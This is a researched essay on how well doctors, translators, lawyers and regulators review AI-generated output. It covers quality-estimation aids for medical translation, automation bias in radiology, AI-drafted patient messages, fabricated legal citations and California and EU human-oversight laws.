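The 65 physicians first decided without help whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They then decided again with one of two aids. Thirty saw a quality estimation label, which rated the translation as consistent with the English, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it. The other 35 saw a back-translation into English, also from Google Translate.

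A combined score for accuracy and confidence rewarded confident right decisions and penalised confident wrong ones. The label raised this score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, but the physicians who saw back-translations were much better at holding back dangerous translations, as these examples show.

| Instruction | Possible harm from the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with label |
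|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics at stated doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Don't drink or drive while taking this painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

The labels explain much of the difference. Nine translations could have caused moderate or worse harm. The software labelled two of them consistent with the English and five as keeping most of the meaning, a label that doesn't show whether the missing part is the dose. If a hospital had released the 14 sentences with the best label and sent the rest to a translator, the translator would have seen seven of those nine, compared with two if it had sent only the four sentences with the worst label.

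With a back-translation, a physician can see what changed and use medical knowledge to judge whether it matters. Back-translation may also have made the physicians warier in general, since those who used it did worse than the other group on translations that were fine. A needless refusal also does harm if the patient then goes home with nothing in Chinese. Yet the physicians had more confidence in quality estimation (2.6 out of 5) than in back-translation (1.6), although those using quality estimation missed more of the harmful translations.

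Back-translation can also hide an error. In the blood-thinner example, "mantenga" is the wrong translation of "hold", but software could reasonably turn it back into "hold". The English would then look correct while the Spanish told the patient to keep taking the drug. The software can also add a mistake when translating back, which makes a good translation look bad. Clinical researchers who translate health questionnaires therefore treat back-translation as one step among several. *Benchmarking AI-Powered Translation of the EQ-5D-5L* (Vashisht, Ward and Muehlhausen, 2026) describes the usual process, which also includes expert review and interviews to find out how people understand the questions.

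In a follow-up study, *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested more aids. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether translated COVID-19 advice was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were safe to share, and half contained planted errors that called for a bilingual person's review. Each participant decided first without an aid and then again with one of four aids.

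| Aid | Correct decisions | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights on suspicious Spanish words | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| A language model's comments on quality | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

To make the table, software wrote questions about the English text, then answered them once from the original and once from the back-translation. For the blood-thinner sentence, a question might be "What should the patient do with the blood thinner before the procedure?" Conflicting answers, such as "stop taking it" and "keep taking it", would reveal the problem. But because the table relies on back-translation, it can hide the same errors that back-translation hides. The table did better than plain back-translation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

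The highlights did not significantly improve decisions, which makes sense because they marked words participants couldn't read. The language model's comments led participants to change right decisions to wrong ones more often than any other aid did, yet participants rated the comments just as helpful as back-translation. In most groups, participants recognised good translations more reliably than bad ones. Even with the best aid, almost one decision in four was wrong.

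These aids could still help the doctor treating a patient with chest pain at 2 a.m. If the back-translation turns "SOB" into an insult, the doctor can write "shortness of breath" and translate the note again. A back-translation that looks right gives the doctor some reassurance, but the US health rule still requires a qualified translator to review the translation.

### How many dangerous errors current software finds

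Software has improved a great deal since Mehandru and colleagues' experiment. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations, then measured what share of the severe errors each program found. xCOMET, which produced the highlights in Ki and colleagues' study, found 33.5%. GPT-5.4 found 45% with standard instructions and 74.7% with the researchers' own instructions and examples. Combining three language models raised this to 82%. Another professional linguist, assessed in the same way, found 65.3%.

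About 29% of the combined system's severe warnings matched no severe error the linguists had marked. Some of these warnings would waste a reviewer's time, though others may point to errors the linguists missed.

How well software detects translation errors depends heavily on the type of error. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) asked language models whether English-to-German translations contained a critical error. They used a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Several models scored 0.96 or higher on a dataset of artificial errors, but none scored above 0.65 on an older dataset with subtler changes of meaning. A hospital that tests software on artificial errors, such as a deleted "not", may therefore get far better results than it will in practice.

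In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) tested the whole approach on Buddhist scriptures in Pali, an ancient Indian language with few expert translators. Three language models translated 15,493 passages into English, and stronger models scored a sample of 3,000 translations. The worst-scoring 10% of the sample contained 81.6% of the major errors.

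That figure is probably too high, because the same models gave the scores and decided which translations contained major errors, though they could consult a human translation when deciding. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, checked 500 translations and found that the models' scores were still the best guide of those tested. A version of COMETKiwi was hardly better than chance, and back-translation added little.

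Models about as strong as the ones that did the translating were clearly worse at finding the errors. This is a problem for any hospital that translates with the best model available, since it has no stronger model to do the checking.

### When selective review leaves fewer errors

Suppose 1,000 machine-translated pages contain 10 critical errors, and reviewers check only what software flags. In Sarti and colleagues' post-editing experiment, each kind of highlight marked at least 62% of the planted errors, and editors who saw highlights corrected about 60%. If software flags 62% of the 10 errors and reviewers correct 60% of those, about 6.3 remain. An unaided reviewer who read all 1,000 pages and corrected 44% of the errors would leave 5.6.

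Selective review therefore leaves fewer errors than this only if *s* × *d* is greater than 0.44. The table shows how many of the 10 errors remain at different rates.

| Share of errors flagged | Reviewers correct 44% | Reviewers correct 60% | Reviewers correct 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.5% (xCOMET) | 8.5 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| 45% (GPT-5.4, standard instructions) | 8.0 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| 62% (highlights in Sarti and colleagues' experiment) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
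| 74.7% (GPT-5.4, improved instructions) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 82% (three models combined) | 6.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |

Selective review can't do better than full review unless flagging a page makes reviewers better at correcting its errors. Otherwise, even perfect software would only match full review's figure of 5.6. If reviewers correct 60% of the flagged errors, the software has to flag more than 73% of all errors for selective review to do better. If it flags 62%, reviewers have to correct more than 71% of those.

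Reviewers might do better on flagged pages because errors are more common there. If the software flags 200 pages containing 6.2 of the errors, those pages have about one error every 32 pages instead of every 100. A reviewer checking a page flagged for one error may also notice a second. But the rates in the table come from different languages and kinds of text, so a hospital would need to measure its own rates.

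### What the saved time could buy

Zouhar and colleagues' post-editors averaged 24 minutes per page. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 pages takes 400 hours, and reviewing only the 200 flagged pages takes 80. The institution could use some of the saved time to have a second person review the flagged pages. In Sarti and colleagues' study, a second unaided editor corrected about 30% of the errors that the first had missed. If that also held for flagged pages, two readers would correct about 72% of the flagged errors, and about 5.5 errors would remain. The two readers would take 160 hours in total and leave slightly fewer errors than one person who took 400 hours to read every page.

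Many institutions don't have 400 hours for checking. If a hospital had only 80 hours and spent them on 200 randomly chosen pages, about 9.1 of the 10 errors would remain. Spending the same hours on the flagged pages would leave 6.3. When checking time is limited, even mediocre software helps, as long as errors are more common on the flagged pages than on the rest.

An agency could also use the saved time to review more documents. Suppose it has 5,000 pages and 400 hours to review them. If it reviewed 1,000 pages in full and released the other 4,000 without review, about 46 critical errors would reach the public. If it reviewed the flagged fifth of all 5,000 pages, about 31 would.

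A US hospital can't use a good score to skip a review that the health rule requires, because none of the rule's conditions for requiring review depends on predicted quality. It could still use the scores to decide which texts get a second reader. If HHS allowed hospitals to hand out unreviewed machine translations at night, the translator could check the lowest-scoring ones first the next morning.

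The greatest uncertainty is about the 800 pages that nobody reads. In the first example, they contain 3.8 critical errors, or about one per 210 pages. If a translator checked 50 of these pages, the sample would have a 79% chance of containing no critical errors, so finding none would be weak evidence that the software works well.

Testing the software directly takes less work. An institution that already plants errors to test its reviewers can run the same documents through the software and count how many of the errors it flags, which takes no reviewer's time. But if the institution copied those errors from translators' past corrections, the test covers only mistakes that somebody noticed, and the software may do worse on mistakes that nobody did.

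## Doctors and lawyers approving AI drafts

Other professionals besides translators also sign text that software has drafted. More than 100 American health systems use generative AI to help staff answer patients' online messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply, and a doctor or nurse sends it, edits it or writes a new one. Doctors ought to be good at this kind of review, because the message and the reply are in the same language and they have trained in the subject for years.

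### Four bad replies out of eighteen

Biro and colleagues tested this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

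- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error. The post-editors who worked without highlights missed 56% of planted critical errors, so the physicians did somewhat worse, though on a very different set of mistakes.

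Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per draft made edits but didn't correct the error. A health system that treated edits as proof of careful review would have counted their reviews as careful.

In a survey after the task, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 15 thought them safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had let through an error that could have reached a patient.

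The simulation had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies. A doctor who overlooks ketoacidosis in a draft might also have overlooked it when writing without one, so some of these misses may be ordinary diagnostic mistakes. The physicians also knew that no real patients were involved. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts made people less watchful, which is plausible, but they did not test this by varying the number of bad drafts.

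Dangerous drafts may be rarer in practice than the 22% in the simulation. In one of the 23 studies covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), cancer specialists judged that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts could cause severe harm or death. If the prevalence effect applies to doctors reading messages, they would miss a larger share of errors at 7% than Biro's participants did at 22%.

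### Most drafts go unused

Staff in real clinics are more suspicious of the drafts. In the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, staff used 12% to 36% of the drafts. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a "near-universal need" for edits before sending. In one pilot, staff sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

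That last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because staff in the same pilot used only 17.5% of the drafts at first. If both figures cover the same drafts, staff sent about one in seven of those they used almost as written. Nobody in these pilots planted errors, so a high rate of editing doesn't show that the edits removed the dangerous parts.

The drafts don't save much time either. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that researchers at New York University found a saving of about 20 seconds, or 7%, per reply. That implies an ordinary reply takes a little under five minutes. In another pilot, physicians spent longer reading, replied no faster and sent longer messages. If a doctor needs half a minute to open the patient's record and check the draft against it, the check takes longer than the 20 seconds saved. A clinic that buys the software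 to save time therefore depends on its doctors doing little extra checking.

### Wrong advice to radiologists

Approving a draft involves several tasks, including reading, diagnosing, editing and deciding whether to believe the software. Experiments in radiology isolate the last of these.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

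| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average. Wrong advice still cut their accuracy almost in half, even though they could look at the image for as long as they liked.

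The table exaggerates the harm from wrong advice, though, because it doesn't show how radiologists perform alone. Suppose the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without any suggestion. Wrong advice would then have lowered their accuracy by 40 points, and right advice would have raised it by the other 20 points of the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the results measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI product, when the researchers have chosen how often that advice is wrong.

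*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI and seven of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers gave the all-clear 19 times either way.

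Experience protected people completely in one experiment and only partly in the other. Both experiments had very few experts, and their tasks differed. A reader can examine one marked blood vessel and dismiss it, while a BI-RADS rating sums up a whole image. I don't think a hospital should conclude from either experiment that its senior staff are immune.

### Trained physicians and flawed advice

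*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

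Three blinded physicians scored the reasoning. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The second group's advice was flawed in only three of the six cases, so if the whole loss came from those three, it was about 28 points per flawed case. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably even larger.

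Everyone in the trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. Participants still made many errors after taking it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations from the software don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested safeguards such as displaying the system's confidence and making users feel accountable for their decisions, but the mammogram experiment didn't test them.

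### When a doctor and software do better together

Some experiments have gone well. In one that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 13 retina specialists judged answers to 21 common patient questions. The answers came from an expert, from chatbots, or from an expert working with GPT-4. The expert with GPT-4 produced the best information overall and reported spending less time than on an answer written from scratch. These were general questions about eye disease, so a specialist could probably judge most of a draft from memory.

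In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could then submit up to three diagnoses, which included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The unassisted doctors also could not look anything up, as doctors ordinarily can.

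The assistant also produced suggestions during the unassisted consultations, but the doctors couldn't see them. This provides the baseline that the mammogram study lacked. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who hadn't seen it still gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, because people and software make some of the same mistakes on hard cases. Seeing the suggestion may account for the 17-point difference, although the difference was not statistically significant.

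This overlap weakens human review, because a doctor who would have made the same mistake without the draft is unlikely to catch it when reviewing one.

In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. A review of 52 clinical studies, reported by Medical Economics in August 2026, found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. One proposed reason is that people, especially highly trained experts, tend to overrule algorithms even when told the algorithms are more accurate.

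Doctors can therefore trust software both too much and too little, sometimes on the same day. In both cases, they fail to tell its good answers from its bad ones. In post-editing, too much trust leaves errors in the text, and too little leads reviewers to add new ones. Under a sign-off rule that only called for more scepticism, reviewers would leave fewer errors in the text but add more of their own.

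### Signing under Rule 11

American lawyers have stronger reasons to check than anyone in these experiments. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. A judge can fine a lawyer who signs without making that inquiry. A translator's certificate, by contrast, usually covers only the finished text.

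The first well-known failure with AI was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, when Judge Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Despite the enormous publicity, lawyers have kept filing invented citations, including some at the most expensive firms. Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge in April 2026, according to AEI's *A ceaseless struggle stopping attorneys from citing fake AI generated content*.

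Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the main list of such cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list had 2,334 cases in late November 2026, up from 1,352 in the spring. Most involve people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose. Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

### What 2,334 cases can't tell a court

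Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may well be right, but the number of cases isn't enough to tell, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have drafted with AI. If they have drafted 80,000, the 800 cases mean that one in 100 went wrong, and if they have drafted eight million, one in 10,000 did.

The count is also incomplete. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, along with a few where AI use remained unconfirmed. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them.

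Even a complete count of the invented citations that reach the courts would not show how well lawyers check AI drafts, because it would leave out the ones lawyers removed. If 1,000 reached the courts, lawyers might have removed 90% of the 10,000 in their drafts, or only about 9% of 1,100.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. But *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting tasks, found that newer models were no longer consistently better. GPT-5.1 invented citations at a significantly higher rate than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, so Charlotin's explanation could still be correct. Lawyers might also be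 checking more, or judges might have tired of writing about invented citations.

A court could fairly easily measure what share of filings cite invented cases. The Free Law Project, the non-profit where Hicks writes, offers software that checks every citation in a document against a database of more than 18 million. A court could run 3,000 randomly chosen filings through it and have a clerk look up any citations it failed to match. If none of the filings cited an invented case, the court could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of all filings did. To compare AI-assisted filings with the rest, the court would also have to ask lawyers how they drafted them.

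### The chairman of the AI subcommittee

The Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, shows how a citation check can fail at a firm that had taken the problem seriously. Brinsa gives a detailed account in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*.

Richard Rollo, who signed the plaintiffs' brief, chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger, a large Delaware firm. He used Perplexity Enterprise, which the firm was trying out under his leadership, to help draft and condense the arguments. He asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without checking them himself.

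The brief cited real cases but included some quotations that did not exist, and it credited the cases with legal principles they did not contain. In January, the other side pointed out to the court the exact passages that were wrong. The next day, Rollo's side filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

On 13 November, Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500. She did not penalize the firm, which had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. She also declined to require Rollo to take an AI ethics course, since he had already completed several and led the firm's own training.

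Will's reasoning is fair to the firm, which could hardly have written a better rule. But the policy required review by an experienced lawyer, and in practice two junior people checked the brief and the experienced lawyer signed it. The brief looked the same as one that Rollo had checked line by line, and the other side found the errors by reading the cases.

Requiring more people to sign a filing doesn't necessarily prevent false citations, because each signer can assume that another has checked them. In February 2026, the US District Court for the District of Kansas found that five lawyers for one party, Lexos, had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities. In a Delaware federal case, the local lawyer took responsibility for a brief's false citations, though he said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge fined only his two colleagues,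 according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a 2026 change to Florida's court rules under which filings must include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". This is harder for a lawyer to sign absent-mindedly than a general promise of diligence, because it makes a claim about particular citations.

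### What it takes to check each kind of draft

"Review" means very different amounts of work in medicine and law, and even within a single legal brief. Hicks distinguishes citations to cases that don't exist, which a free lookup exposes, from citations to real cases that don't support the argument, which someone has to read the case to catch.

| Question for the reviewer | What the reviewer needs | Who else might notice a mistake |
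|---|---|---|
| Does this case exist? | A free database and about a minute | The opposing lawyer or the judge |
| Does the case support the argument? | The decision, and time to read it | The opposing lawyer or the judge |
| Is this translation accurate? | The source text, and about 24 minutes a page to post-edit | Someone who reads both languages |
| Is this reply safe for the patient? | The patient's message and record, and a fresh diagnosis | The patient, perhaps after getting worse |

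Looking up every case in a brief with 30 citations takes half an hour by hand. Reading the relevant part of each decision takes seven and a half hours, at 15 minutes each. A busy lawyer might only look up the cases and then say they had checked the citations. In *Leiske*, looking up the cases would have found nothing wrong, because they were real.

The effort of checking probably explains part of the pattern, but not all of it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to software as its output becomes harder to verify. Yet at least 13 of Biro's 20 physicians let through the misspelt medicine, the easiest error to check, which they could have found without opening a record. Almost as many missed it as missed the child's ketoacidosis, the most demanding error to check, which 15 let through. Post-editors likewise did worst on acronyms, which they could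 have compared letter by letter in seconds.

The invented citations are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that reviewers miss errors because checking takes too much effort. A minute's search would have exposed each one, but lawyers may catch nearly all the fake cases in their drafts because checking is so quick, and the 800 known failures may be the tiny fraction they missed.

It is more useful to distinguish people who don't look from people who look but see what they expect. Rollo didn't look, whereas Dratsch's radiologists examined an image that contained the answer and most of them still went along with the wrong rating. Software can help with the first failure by blocking the filing of a brief until every citation has been matched. That wouldn't help the radiologists, who might do better if they had to record their own rating before seeing the AI's, although this would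 use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Biro's physicians could have failed in either way, and the published results don't distinguish between the two. Two of their four errors were also omissions. The reply about stomach viruses may have contained no false sentences. To find the error, a doctor had to set the reply aside, read the parent's description of the child and think of diabetes. A translator restoring a deleted "no" also has to notice that something is missing, but can find it in the source sentence, while the doctor has only the symptoms to work from.

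The threat of punishment separates the professions less clearly than one might expect. Lawyers face fines and public embarrassment and still file bad citations, but without knowing the rate of bad citations, nobody can say whether they would file ten times as many if judges were lenient. A $2,500 fine is also modest for a senior lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. It equals two and a half hours' work, a third of the time needed to read those 30 decisions. Damage to a lawyer's reputation is presumably a much stronger deterrent.

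Unlike doctors, lawyers face an opponent who is paid to find their mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often spot the invented cases and judges sometimes do, which is how Charlotin can count them. Nobody does the same checking for a patient who receives a reassuring message about a stomach virus, so the lack of a similar list for medicine doesn't show that doctors make fewer mistakes. A health system could pay a second doctor to check 100 sent replies a month against the patients' records, looking for errors as an opposing lawyer would. At five minutes each, this would take a little over eight hours.

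## Laws requiring human oversight of other AI output

Legislators have written human review into laws on many kinds of AI output, from messages that doctors send to patients to decisions about who loses a job. These laws differ in who must review the output, what that person must examine, and what happens if nobody reviews it. None of the provisions described here requires anyone to measure how many of the software's errors reviewers catch.

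### A notice that disappears after review

Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), a hospital, clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must tell them that AI generated the message and how to reach a person. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email and stay on the screen throughout an online chat. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills.

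A clinic can leave out the notice and the contact instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Like the US health rule on translation, the law doesn't define review. It sets no minimum time and doesn't require the reviewer to open the patient's record or the clinic to note who reviewed what. The reviewer can be anyone licensed under the part of California law that governs the health professions. Other rules on what dentists may do would presumably prevent a dentist from approving a reply about chest pain, but this law, read literally, would allow it.

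According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill required the notice even after a human review, but allowed the notice to mention that a provider had reviewed the message. By August 2024 the exemption had replaced these provisions, according to a list of recent amendments from the Medical Board of California (2024).

One argument for the exemption is that a doctor who has rewritten most of a draft shouldn't have to tell the patient that AI generated it. Another is that if even reviewed messages needed the notice, a clinic would have less reason to pay anyone to review the drafts.

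But the exemption gives clinics an incentive to do the quickest reading that counts as a review. A nurse with 200 drafts to review in a day would need about 33 minutes at ten seconds each, or six hours and 40 minutes at two minutes each, and the clinic could drop the notice from all 200 in either case.

The patient may then be worse informed than if nobody had reviewed the message. Suppose 30 of 1,000 drafts contain a dangerous mistake. Without review, all 30 reach patients, each with a notice and a way to contact someone. If doctors review the drafts and miss two-thirds of the mistakes, as the physicians in the 2025 simulation did, 20 reach patients, possibly without the notice or the contact information. Review is still better unless the notice would have led patients to question at least ten of the 30 messages. The earlier version of the bill would have combined review with the notice,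 so those 20 patients would have had a warning.

AB 3030 doesn't require clinics to report how often they use the exemption, so the state has no count of AI-drafted messages that go out without a notice. Carolyn Metnick, a health lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, has warned clinics not to let review become a "rubber stamp". Staff in the early pilots left most drafts unused, but that could change as the drafts improve.

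### Who decides that a scan is unnecessary

American health insurers often decide in advance whether a treatment is medically necessary and refuse to pay if they think it isn't. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, must make the decision "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the individual circumstances.

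This describes the human decision in much more detail than AB 3030 does, because it lists what the person has to look at. A physician who reads only the software's summary has arguably not met the requirement, even if the summary is right.

The law is also stricter about refusals than approvals, which an insurer's ordinary staff may make. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans* (2024), a letter to insurers, describes the physician requirement as applying to denials, delays and modifications. On that reading, physicians spend their time on the decisions that could leave a patient without care. The statute itself refers to any "determination of medical necessity", which could include approvals.

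The law sets deadlines of five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, but no minimum time that a physician must spend on a refusal.

Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a knee scan because the patient has not tried six weeks of physiotherapy, but page 14 of her record shows that she completed eight weeks at another clinic. A physician who reads the record will probably approve the scan, while one who just accepts the recommendation will refuse it under their own name.

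A regulator has some ways to find out which kind of physician an insurer employs. When an insurer refuses a request, it must explain the clinical reasons and give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. It must also open its software to inspection. The regulator also checks compliance during regular on-site surveys.

So far, much of the process relies on insurers' own assurances. The Department of Managed Health Care asked insurers to explain how they and their contractors use AI, submit their policies, and "affirm" that they meet each requirement. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), the guidance from the state's other insurance regulator, repeats the rule on who must decide. It doesn't explain how an inspector could tell whether a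 physician made the decision or only clicked to approve it.

Computer logs would be a good start for checking whether people actually review AI output. If a physician refused 400 requests in an eight-hour day, each took 72 seconds on average, which is hardly enough to open a record and find the relevant page. Logs can show that a review was too fast to be real, but a long review time may only mean that the physician took a break.

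The rate at which physicians accept the software's recommendations doesn't show whether they check them. A 98% rate could mean that the software is very accurate or that nobody is checking it. To find out, a regulator could require the insurer to add 50 test files in which the record plainly contradicts a recommendation to refuse coverage, and count how many the physicians refuse anyway.

The regulator could also give 200 real refusals to independent physicians who can't see what the software recommended. If they would have approved 40, the software may have swayed the insurer's staff, but physicians also disagree with one another about hard cases. The regulator would need to compare that figure with the one for refusals that physicians made without software. SB 1120 requires insurers to review the software's performance periodically, which would be a natural time to test their physicians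 too.

### Evidence to support a dismissal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, a California law on firing and disciplining workers, on 30 September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), an employer may not dismiss or discipline someone solely because of an automated system's output. If the employer relies primarily on that output, a person must corroborate it. If the person can't, or concludes that the output is wrong, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

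Under AB 3030, as is usual, a message goes out if the reviewer notices no problem. SB 947 reverses that default by requiring the reviewer to stop a dismissal if they find nothing to support the software's output, so a minimal review should in principle protect the worker.

The weak point is that a reviewer may corroborate the system's output with the same data the system used. Suppose software reports that a warehouse worker was idle for three hours, when her scanner was actually broken. The scanner's log will show no activity for those hours, so a manager who checks it will think the report is correct. A colleague could have explained what happened. An earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation" and listed witness interviews among the possible evidence, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law still allows interviews, but a busy manager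 may prefer the log.

The employer must tell the worker that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision, and must provide someone to contact. The worker can also ask for a description of the data the system used about them. In this example, the worker would immediately see that the three hours were missing and know why.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers far more kinds of decision. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

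- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

These duties fall first on the provider, the company that supplies the system. It must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation using it to put in place. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for considering an output. A recruiter with one afternoon to review 300 ranked applications could have every ability listed in the law and still read only the top ten.

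Few laws mention a psychological weakness by name, and the clause on automation bias shows that legislators took the research seriously. But it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias. A provider might try to comply with a page in the manual or a warning on the screen, although it would be much harder to prove that these work than that they exist. Even the specially trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when the advice was flawed.

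The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

Suppose a system produces 100 matches, of which 80 are wrong, and one checker wrongly confirms half of the 80, leaving 40 people mistakenly under suspicion. A second checker with the same error rate, but whose errors were independent of the first's, would reduce that number to 20. The same lookalike may fool both checkers, just as pairs of post-editors tended to miss the same errors, so the number would probably be between 20 and 40. The second check also loses some correct matches. If each checker recognises 90% of the 20 genuine matches, one checker confirms 18 and two confirm about 16.

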